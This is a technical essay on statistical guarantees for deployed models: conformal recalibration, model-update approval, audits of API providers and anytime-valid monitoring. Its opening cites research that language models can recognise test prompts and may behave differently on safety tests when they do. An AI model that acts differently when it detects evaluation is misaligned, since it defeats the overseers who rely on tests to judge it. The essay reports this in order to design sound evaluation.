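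Language models carry information about such cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. In all six, its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, which means it would score a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

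It is less clear whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal signs of test recognition. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary result from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

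These studies mostly concern safety rather than ordinary accuracy, so they do not show how far off a warranted error rate would be. A seller can avoid having to estimate that gap by drawing the calibration cases at random from real use and labelling them afterwards. The model has then already answered them under the same conditions as every other customer request, and nothing in the input marks the cases an inspector will later check.

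## Do the guarantees survive recalibration and model updates?

So far we have assumed that the seller calibrates once and then leaves the system alone. But a seller may want to adjust the cut-off as errors come in, or replace the model. Adjusting the cut-off can keep the average error rate near its target under any shift in the data, though it involves a tradeoff, while replacing the model voids the old certificate.

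### Adjusting the cut-off after every case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed making the sets larger after an error and slightly smaller after a success. Their rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the 5% target, and the working target αₜ is the rate the system uses to compute its cut-off when case t arrives. The term errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size the seller fixes in advance.

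With γ = 0.01, a correct set raises the working target by 0.05 percentage points and an error lowers it by 0.95 points. One error cancels 19 correct sets, which is the ratio of errors to correct sets at a 5% error rate. If the working target starts at 5% and a batch of shiny steel causes six errors in a row, it falls to −0.7%. No cut-off gives a negative error rate, so the system returns every class. These sets contain no errors, so the working target is back at zero after 14 parts.

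The guarantee comes from adding up the steps. After T cases,

number of errors = αT + (starting αₜ − final αₜ)/γ.

The working target can never fall more than γ below 0, because below 0 the system returns every class and the next step has to be upwards. It can never rise more than γ above 1 either, because above 1 the system returns an empty set, which is always wrong. The average error rate over T cases therefore differs from the target by at most

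(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the gap is at most 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.96 points after 10,000. The proof uses no probability and no assumption about where the cases come from, so the bound holds under covariate shift and concept shift, and even if a subcontractor hand-picks every part.

Most of that 9.6-point gap is on the harmless side, where the system makes too few errors. The working target starts only 5 points above zero, so it can't fall far. By the formula for the number of errors, the first 1,000 parts can contain at most 50 + (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01 = 56 errors.

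Later months can be worse, because the working target rises during an easy stretch. After 500 parts without an error, it has risen from 5% to 30%. If a difficult alloy then arrives, the next 1,000 parts can contain up to 81 errors. Even with 81 errors, the average over all 1,500 parts would be only 5.4%, but the factory's contract counts errors by the month, so the seller would owe €10,000.

A seller can prevent this by setting a lower α and capping the working target. With α at 4% and the working target capped at 9%, a month of 1,000 parts can contain at most 40 + (0.09 + 0.01)/0.01 = 50 errors, whatever happens to the data, so the seller never owes the payment. None of the methods in the earlier sections guarantees anything about the number of errors in a particular month.

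The system may still stop being useful. If the model fails completely, the rule keeps the count low by returning every class for most parts, which sends them to the human inspector. The seller also needs the correct class of each part before the next one arrives. In the factory, a human has to inspect every part to provide it, so the system saves no work. Gibbs and Candès list delayed and batched labels as open problems.

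The rule suits tasks where the correct answer soon becomes known without extra work, and Gibbs and Candès tested it on two such tasks with a 90% coverage target. In the first, they predicted the daily volatility of share prices. With a fixed working target, coverage fell far below 90% for some shares, such as those of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule performed well for all 12 shares they examined. In the second, they simulated the night of the 2020 US presidential election, with results arriving from east to west. Coverage with a fixed target dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive rule kept it at about 90%.

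They repeated the share-price test with a cruder conformal score, which did not scale the prediction errors to the expected volatility. Coverage then swung much further from 90%, although the bound on the long-run average was the same. A larger step size partly fixed this, but it also makes the set sizes less stable.

### Rolling risk control

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the rule to any bounded loss. Their method, rolling risk control, adjusts a setting θ, where a larger θ gives larger sets:

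θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(lₜ − r).

Here lₜ is the loss on case t and r is the target risk. The gap between the average loss and the target again shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof requires that the loss is always below r when the set contains every possible answer and above r when the set is empty. In the factory, a new kind of defect outside the four classes would violate the first condition, because even a set containing all four classes would be wrong.

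Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a system that estimates the distance from a car to each point in a road scene. The system gave a range of distances for each pixel, aiming for 80% of the ranges to contain the true distance, and it kept training on new images throughout the test. Average coverage over 2,000 images was 80.00%. However, the ranges were 18 metres long on average, and the guarantee does not limit their length.

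Timans and colleagues describe this kind of updating as sequential testing. Excess losses accumulate as evidence that the risk is too high, and the method responds by enlarging the sets instead of raising an alarm. A failing model therefore sends more and more parts to the inspector, while the error count stays near its target. This makes a cap on referrals even more necessary in a warranty on such a system than in a warranty on a system with a fixed cut-off.

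These guarantees apply to averages over time. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) presents a method meant to provide a stronger, PAC-style guarantee for systems that keep learning from feedback. The method achieved this in experiments that included breast cancer diagnosis.

### A certificate belongs to one version

Rolling risk control allows the model to change after every case, because it adjusts the setting in response to later errors. A PAC-style certificate has no such feedback and applies to one fixed system, so it lapses when the seller installs a new model, even a better one.

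Suppose the old model's top answer is right for 90% of parts, and for half of the rest the system returns a set of several classes that includes the right one, so the error rate is 5%. The retrained model's top answer is right for 94% of parts, but the model assigns its top answer nearly all the probability, so at the old cut-off the system returns a single class every time. The error rate therefore rises to 6%, even though the top answer is right more often.

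One remedy is to run the same 1,000 calibration parts through the new model and compute a new cut-off. The new cut-off is valid if nobody used those parts to develop the new model. If the seller trained on them, or studied which ones the old model got wrong, the new model will do better on them than on other parts, and the cut-off will be too low.

Fresh parts avoid that problem, but repeated testing raises the chance of issuing a false certificate. Suppose the seller releases an update every month and tests each one on fresh parts at 95% confidence. If all twelve versions have a true error rate just above 5%, each has up to a 5% chance of passing. The chance of at least one false certificate during the year is then up to 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

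To bring this back to 5%, the seller can divide δ by twelve and test each version at the 0.42% level. That raises the smallest possible sample, which allows no errors, from 59 parts to 107. Even a good version, with a true error rate of 2%, would get through 107 parts without an error only about 12% of the time. Testing on 1,000 parts would allow some errors, but our factory produces only 1,000 parts a month, so someone would have to inspect all of them.

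The seller can use one test set for the whole year if all twelve versions exist before anyone looks at the results. The same division by twelve is then enough, because the Bonferroni correction does not require independent tests.

Usually, though, the seller designs each update after seeing how the last one did. Suppose an outside tester keeps the parts secret and tells the seller only whether each version passed. The first version is fixed in advance, the second can depend on one result, the third on two, and so on. Over twelve versions, the seller could therefore submit any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 possible versions, and dividing δ by 4,095 makes the guarantee hold for all of them at once.

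| Versions tested for a 5% limit, at 95% confidence overall | Parts needed with no errors | Errors allowed in 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59 | 38 |
| Twelve, on fresh parts or all designed in advance | 107 | 32 |
| Twelve, on the same secret parts, with only pass or fail reported | 221 | 23 |

Reusing the same 1,000 secret parts all year takes far less work than inspecting 12,000, but it is valid only if production has not shifted in the meantime. If the tester also reveals which parts a version got wrong, the seller can tailor the next version to those parts, and the statistical correction for reusing them no longer works.

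Old test data may also lack an input that a new version needs. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, note that the methods machine-learning competitions use for repeated testing cannot evaluate an update that uses a previously unmeasured input. For example, if the seller adds an ultrasound sensor, last year's photographs of parts cannot be used to test the new version because they include no ultrasound readings.

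### When small losses add up

Many updates undergo a weaker test of whether the new version is about as good as the current one. If each update may be half a percentage point worse than the last, twelve updates can take the error rate from 3% to 9%. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved.

Feng and colleagues simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and made the other at most 5 points worse. In the first simulation, each version the developer proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was acceptable,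 but every two updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

They compared six approval policies. These are the final sensitivities in three of the simulations (specificity followed a similar pattern):

| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and improve | Developer retrains on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
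| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing each update with the original version prevented bio-creep there, but in the second simulation it let the developer release updates that lost much of the earlier improvement. Refusing all updates was the worst policy in the other two simulations.

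Under the last two policies, a new version must test as acceptable against earlier approved versions as well as the latest one. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. Each new proposal also uses part of an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. The seller gets the budget back as old tests leave the window. Under the ratio policy, the seller also gets extra budget when a version tests as better than the previous benchmark.

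These limits assume that the ranking of the versions stays fairly constant. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking change over time, the policy that limits bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Versions that looked good during testing were worse later. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that such error control holds only if the data come from one unchanging distribution. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their two policies cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance. They mention a possible solution, which is a full review by human experts every couple of years with automatic approvals in between.

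A contract that permits any update which "does not materially reduce performance" has the same flaw as comparison with the latest version. Testing every update against the warranted 5% limit is safer because the limit stays fixed. The error rate could still rise from 3% to just under 5%, and a customer who relied on 3% would have no claim.

### Agreeing on the changes in advance

Medical regulation already has a procedure for model updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Later changes generally require a new submission. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Congress explicitly authorized such plans in 2022, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

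The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is the August version of a document that the agency first finalised in December 2024. The manufacturer includes a plan in its application for the device that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance covers all three main routes to market for devices.

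The permission is narrow. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises that the manufacturer must carry out each change exactly as the plan prescribes, and that any deviation or change outside the plan still requires a new submission. Similarly, under a separate draft guidance for medical devices in general, manufacturers should include only a few specific changes that they can verify, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

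A study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues looked at AI-enabled devices between 2023 and 2025 and found that most manufacturers were not using these plans, according to RAPS.

A warranty could use the same format. For the factory, the plan might allow monthly retraining on new photographs but no new camera. It would state how many fresh parts each version must be tested on, how many errors it may make, who holds the test parts and how the parties divide δ over the year. A version that failed would stay out of use, and a change outside the plan would suspend the certificate until the parties agreed on a new test. Most of these terms are statistical choices that the parties have to make themselves. Feng and colleagues found no specific approval rules in the FDA's 2019 proposal and wrote their paper to try to fill that gap.

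### Detecting changes that the provider does not disclose

A change control plan works only if the customer finds out about changes. Many customers reach a language model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, and they cannot see which model produced it. The provider may have switched to a smaller model or quantized the original, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing costs. (Whether payment terms can remove the temptation is a separate question.)

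Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical test of whether two collections of text come from the same source. The customer needs a reference sample, either from a trusted copy of the model or from the same API at an earlier date. The test works as follows:

1. Send the same prompts to both sources and collect several answers to each. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers per prompt.
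2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Add the average count for pairs within the reference sample to the average for pairs within the API sample, then subtract twice the average for pairs that mix the two. If the sources are the same, the result should be close to zero.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the result. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

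With a 5% false-alarm rate, this test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect 16-bit precision, a mild form of quantization. It detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, in the summer of 2024. The answers from 11 of them differed from those of the original Llama models published by Meta, some by as much as a different model's would. Each audit cost less than $1, so a customer could easily afford one every month.

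Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got weaker results when they studied providers who try to avoid detection. Such a provider can send only some requests to the cheaper model. These are the detection rates in the two studies, all at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Change behind the API | Study | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Different model, from another family | Gao and colleagues | 100% |
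| Different model, both from the Llama family | Gao and colleagues | about 75% in two examples |
| Quantized or watermarked model | Gao and colleagues | 77% (median) |
| Smaller model, quantized to 8 bits | Cai and colleagues | below 20%, usually near 5% |
| Larger model, quantized to 8 bits for 20% of requests | Cai and colleagues | about 5% |

A 5% chance of detection is no better than the false-alarm rate, so the test gives no information in that case. Yet switching only some of the requests to another model can be enough to breach a warranty. If the advertised model errs on 4% of cases and a cheaper one on 10%, sending a fifth of the requests to the cheaper one raises the error rate to 5.2%. A model that much worse would probably be easier to detect than the quantized copy that Cai and colleagues mixed in, and a larger sample would also make detection easier.

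Other checks on the text were no better at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. Asking the model for its name does not reveal its precision, and the provider can instruct it to give a false name. A provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model, so customers should draw their audit prompts from their own ordinary work.

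False alarms are also a problem. Cai and colleagues note that different software for running the same model can produce noticeably different text, so an honest provider might fail the audit. A real difference may also be harmless. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how much the text differed and how much accuracy differed. A failed audit is therefore a good reason to repeat the accuracy test, but not a good enough reason to pay out on the warranty.

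Passing an audit doesn't prove much either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns against treating a pass as a certificate of faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further by estimating what share of requests to such resellers went to a substitute model.

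Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation. Some APIs report the probability the model gave each token, which is a much more sensitive sign of a change in the model than the text it generates. But the customer needs a copy of the model for comparison, and the provider can stop reporting the probabilities at any time.

Cai and colleagues consider a trusted execution environment the most robust solution. This is a sealed area of a processor that can attest which program and model it is running. In their test with a small Llama model, it reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, and by about 15% with a single request. The customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider has to agree to offer the service. A warranty could then name the exact model that the seller certified, and the customer could tell from any change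 in the hardware's report that the certificate no longer applied.

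## How can continuous monitoring detect a breach?

An unchanged model can still breach the warranty if the parts change. Regular random inspections can reveal the breach. Suppose the inspector learns the correct class of each inspected part immediately (late and missing labels are a separate problem).

### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

Running an ordinary statistical test on fresh parts every Friday, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, can make a false alarm likely over a year. If the true error rate is exactly 5% all year, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is up to 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

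Pooling all the parts since the start of the contract slows the build-up but does not stop it. Ramdas and Wang explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025) that with most ordinary tests, a person who keeps adding data and retesting is certain to eventually reject a true claim. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022) with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They calculated a lower limit on the rate of heads, designed to exceed the true rate in at most 10% of runs. The limit met that standard when they calculated it once per run, but when they recalculated it as the tosses came in, the share of runs with at least one wrong limit quickly passed 10%.

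The inspector could divide the 5% among the weeks, as in the Bonferroni correction. With no fixed end date, the shares have to shrink over time, for example in proportion to 1/i² for week i. The test in week 52 would run at the 0.001% level, so it would miss all but the largest problems. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that limits corrected this way were much looser than those from the method below.

### A bet against the promise

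Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and suspects that the system is worse than promised. Before each inspection the gambler chooses a stake λ. The inspector then finds the loss z, which is 1 or 0, and the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(z − ε), where ε is the promised limit. After t parts the gambler has

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)).

With ε = 5% and a stake of 1.05, each error doubles the money and each correct set costs about 5% of it. No real money has to change hands, since M is just a score that the inspector keeps. (Whether payments should follow it is a question for the payment terms.)

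If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet is fair. In general the average multiplier is 1 + λ(risk − ε), which is at most 1 whenever the risk is within the limit. The gambler may use all past results to choose λ but must fix it before seeing the next result. λ must stay between 0 and 1/ε, which is 20 here, so that the money never goes below zero.

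Under these rules, no betting strategy or choice of when to stop can raise the expected value of M above 1 while the promise holds. A process with this property is an e-process. The parts don't have to be independent, as long as the risk at each step, given everything that came before, is at most ε.

Suppose the inspector stops and raises an alarm when M first reaches 20, and let p be the chance that this ever happens while the promise holds. The expected value of M at the stopping point is at least 20 × p and at most 1, so p is at most 5%. In general, an alarm at 1/δ has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It makes the test anytime-valid, so the inspector can check M after every part. Ramdas and Wang also prove that a new inspector can continue from the current value of M with different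 stakes.

### How long detection takes

If the true error rate is q, the best constant stake is (q − ε)/(ε(1 − ε)). An error then multiplies M by q/ε, and a correct set multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − ε). The logarithm of M grows on average by

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

per part. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Ramdas and Wang prove that no e-process can keep up a faster rate of growth when the data are independent draws from one distribution. For a true rate of 10% it is 0.0207. The alarm needs M to reach 20, whose logarithm is 3.0, so detection takes about 3.0/0.0207 = 145 parts. These are the figures for other error rates:

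| True error rate | Best stake | An error multiplies M by | Inspected parts needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.21 | 1.2 | about 3,020 |
| 7% | 0.42 | 1.4 | about 800 |
| 8% | 0.63 | 1.6 | about 370 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 2 | about 145 |
| 14% | 1.89 | 2.8 | about 50 |

The true averages are slightly higher because the last error usually carries M past 20. At a 10% error rate this adds at most 34 parts.

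If the inspector checked every part, the factory would detect a 10% error rate within a week and a 6% rate after three months. If the inspector checked only 100 parts a month, detecting the 10% rate would take six weeks and the 6% rate two and a half years. A contract that pays only on strong evidence therefore protects the factory well against a serious failure but hardly at all against a small one.

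Continuous checking need not take more data than a single test. Ramdas and Wang compare the two for a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, with a 5% error probability in each direction. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. A sequential test that tracks the same kind of likelihood ratio, and can stop early in favour of either coin, needed about 139 on average.

### Choosing the stake

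The table assumes that the inspector knows the true error rate, which nobody does. If the inspector bets for a rate of 10% and the true rate is below about 7.2%, say 6%, M tends to shrink and the alarm may never come. Betting for 6% is safer, but if the true rate is 10%, the alarm takes about 340 parts instead of 145.

One solution is to split the €1 into two equal pots, one betting for 6% and the other for 10%. The total is still an e-process, and detection takes at most about 180 parts at a 10% error rate and 3,720 at 6%. Timans and colleagues instead learn the stake from past results. They set it to

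(m − ε)/(s² + (m − ε)²),

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the losses so far, and keep it between 0 and 1/(2ε). The stake is zero as long as the average loss is within the limit, so M does not lose value during a good period.

With a fixed stake, those losses can cause long delays. Suppose the system runs at exactly 5% for 1,000 parts and then jumps to 10%, while the stake stays at 1.05. By the jump, M has typically fallen to about 0.00000006. M then takes about 950 more parts to reach 20.

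The inspector can avoid this by starting a new bet at every part and raising an alarm when any bet reaches the threshold. Earlier losses then no longer matter, but the guarantee is weaker. According to Podkopaev and Ramdas, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. With a threshold of 20, that could be only 20 parts, so the threshold has to be much higher. With a threshold of 20,000, it is at least 20,000 parts, or 20 months of production. Detecting a jump to 10% then takes about 480 parts, whenever the jump happens.

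### No alarm is not proof of compliance

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a breach. A system with a 6% error rate will usually go a month or two without an alarm, so the seller can't cite the lack of an alarm during that time as evidence that the warranty holds.

To get positive evidence, the seller can reverse the bet and multiply M by 1 + λ(ε − z) for each part. The gambler now gains from correct sets and cannot expect to make money if the error rate is 5% or more. When M reaches 20, the seller can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With the best stake, this takes about 250 parts if the true rate is 2% and about 2,660 if it is 4%. If the system makes no errors, it takes 59 parts, the same as in a fixed-sample test.

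Timans and colleagues point out that this works only if the data come from one unchanging distribution, in which case the evidence remains good indefinitely. But if the error rate can change, a high M shows only that the rate was below 5% at some point. A seller could build up a large M during an easy spring and still show it to the factory in autumn, after the new steel had arrived.

### The rate at each moment or the average so far?

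When the error rate changes over time, a promise that it "will not exceed 5%" can apply to the rate at every step, which Timans and colleagues test, or to the average rate since the start, which Podkopaev and Ramdas test.

Suppose the system's error rate is 2% for ten months and then 14%. The average since the start doesn't exceed 5% until the fourth bad month, and by the end of that month the factory has received about 560 wrong sets since the rate rose. If the promise covers every moment, the seller is in breach as soon as the rate rises, and a well-chosen bet can detect this within about 50 parts.

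Suppose instead that the rate is 2% for eleven months of the year and 14% every December, when a difficult alloy comes in. The average is 3%, so the seller keeps a promise about the average. But a gambler who bets only in December will soon reach 20. The betting test is therefore unsuitable for a promise about the average, because it can raise an alarm when the seller has kept it.

For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas use their betting-based limits only when every case has the same expected loss. When the risk drifts, they use empirical-Bernstein limits, which remain valid for the running average. In a simulation where the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points, these limits consistently detected the harmful rise in the average error rate.

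### Ignoring harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm that goes off only when a shift does real damage. Their method compares the error rate in deployment with the rate before deployment:

1. Use a labelled sample from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the original error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After each new labelled case or batch, calculate a lower limit on the error rate in deployment.
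4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit is higher than the upper limit plus the tolerance.

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. One way to build it is to run a separate bet against every possible error rate. The lower limit is then the smallest rate against which the gambler has not yet reached the threshold. If each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

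They tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, and distorted the images in several ways. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful. To a person this looks like the mildest of the distortions, so an inspector judging by eye could easily have worried about the wrong ones. In another test, with a tolerance of 5 points, they added fog to CIFAR-10 photographs. The system returned sets of labels with a 10% error limit, and only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently triggered the alarm.

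Uncertainty in the original error rate makes the alarm slower. In one of their simulations, the upper limit on that rate, estimated from 1,000 cases, was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a 5-point tolerance, the lower limit in deployment had to be about 7.5 points above the original measurement to trigger the alarm. A warranty with a fixed maximum error rate avoids this problem, because the inspector can compare the lower limit directly with the promised 5%.

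### Tracking many cut-offs at once

A seller may also want to know which other cut-offs would still be safe. Timans and colleagues run one bet for each possible cut-off and discard a cut-off when its bet reaches 1/δ. If no cut-offs are left, changing the cut-off won't help and the seller needs to update the model itself.

They tested this on three tasks, each with a 10% error limit and a 10% false-alarm limit:

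- A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had to flag photographs of house numbers as outliers, while the share of outliers rose by 5 points every 200 cases.
- A classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 had to identify land use from 2013 to 2017.
- A model of a ship's gas turbine had to estimate the wear on the compressor as the wear got worse.

They compared the betting test with a simple method that raises an alarm when the recent average loss exceeds 10%. The table gives the delay in number of cases, averaged over 50 runs.

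| Task | Recent cases used | Delay, simple average | Cut-offs with too many false alarms, simple average | Delay, betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images | 365 | 137 | 3% | 239 |
| Ship turbine | 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these runs, so it was more cautious than the 10% limit required. The simple average was faster partly because it often raised the alarm too early. Processing ten cases at each step instead of one cut the betting test's delay on outliers from 349 steps to 176, but used five times as many labelled cases in total.

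The false-alarm guarantee applies to each cut-off separately. With 100 safe cut-offs, up to ten could raise a false alarm at some point, on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover a seller who keeps switching to whichever cut-off looks best, unless the seller corrects for multiple tests. Neither limit affects a warranty on one fixed cut-off.

### Testing whether the data have changed

Conformal test martingales use the same kind of bet to test exchangeability instead of the error rate. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like the money in a fair game. The method gives each new case a conformal p-value based on how its score ranks among the earlier scores. If all the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the gambler tests exchangeability by betting that they are not.

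In Prinster and colleagues' version, a bet on small p-values multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. A part with a p-value of 0.03 multiplies it by 1.47, and one with a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so Ville's inequality applies again. The gambler can also bet on large p-values, so the alarm can go off when the new parts are easier than the old ones and the error rate has fallen.

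The alarm can also miss a breach. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points. When the shift was present from the first case, the martingales did not grow, because the shifted cases were exchangeable with each other. For the same reason, a system that has been wrong 10% of the time since installation might never set off the alarm. When 100 normal cases came first, most of the martingales still missed the shift. Slow drifts produced similar results whether they were harmful or not. M can also fall again as the shifted data become the new normal.

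### WATCH

WATCH, Prinster and colleagues' method, is designed to ignore covariate shifts that the system can adapt to. It runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs, and when it detects a change, WATCH starts to reweight the calibration data with estimated likelihood ratios. The main martingale bets on the weighted p-values, which need labels. If the weights are right and the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed, these p-values are again uniformly distributed and the main martingale should not grow.

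The two martingales together suggest what has gone wrong:

| Inputs | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights can correct |
| Change detected | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept shift |

In the factory, a moderate increase in shiny steel should produce the pattern in the first row, and tighter tolerances should produce the pattern in the last. The difference would help the parties decide who is responsible. The diagnosis isn't certain, though, because some concept shifts also change the photographs, and errors in the estimated weights can also trigger an alarm.

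Prinster and colleagues first tested WATCH on a harmless shift in American medical spending data. The ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH raised none and narrowed the prediction intervals while keeping their coverage on target. In a second test, they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs at three levels of severity. The ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm at the mildest level, when more than half the images were still unaltered, whereas WATCH did so only at the most severe.

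They then compared how quickly WATCH and the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected harmful concept shifts. The table gives the average delay over 200 runs, measured in cases. The first two columns of results are for versions that allow a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for versions that keep restarting, with an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
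|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast in the first comparison, but the restarting versions were much closer in speed. Part of its advantage comes from not needing a second labelled sample to estimate the original error rate. It also uses the full ranking of each score, while an error count records only whether the score was above the cut-off.

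The speed comes from testing a different claim, which is a serious limitation for a warranty. If half the parts are shiny and the factory keeps the original cut-off, its error rate is 14%. But if WATCH estimates the weights correctly, its main martingale has no tendency to grow, because the relation between photographs and labels has not changed. The lack of an alarm is reassuring only if the system also uses the new weights to choose its prediction sets.

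Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory because the first four versions of the paper left out an assumption they now call bag sufficiency. Under this assumption, each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. A subcontractor who changes the coating after every rejected part would violate it, because the next part then depends on the latest result. Without the assumption, each p-value can be evenly spread on its own and still depend on the others, which invalidates the false-alarm guarantee. The corrected paper shows this with an example of three observations. The researchers found the gap with help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. They state that their experiments and practical claims are unaffected, because the assumption holds automatically for the covariate shifts that WATCH tests.

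### Which test matches the contract?

The right test depends on what the seller promised:

| Method | What triggers the alarm | Promise that it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly count | More than 50 errors in 1,000 parts | "No month will have more than 50 errors" |
| Betting test | Strong evidence that the error rate has exceeded 5% at some point | "The error rate will never exceed 5%" |
| Confidence sequence for the running average | Strong evidence that the average rate since the start exceeds 5% | "The error rate will average at most 5%" |
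| Comparison with the rate before deployment | Strong evidence of a rise larger than the tolerance | "The error rate will not rise by more than 5 points" |
| Conformal test martingale | Evidence of any change in the data | None |
| WATCH | Evidence of a change that weighting cannot correct | None, but it could trigger a duty to investigate |

The factory's contract refers to the error rate in each month. If that means the measured rate, counting the errors is enough. If it means the underlying rate, the parties can run one ordinary test at the end of each month and have the seller pay if there are 63 or more errors. The seller would then pay in about 4% of months if the true rate is exactly 5%, about 37% if it is 6%, and 82% if it is 7%.

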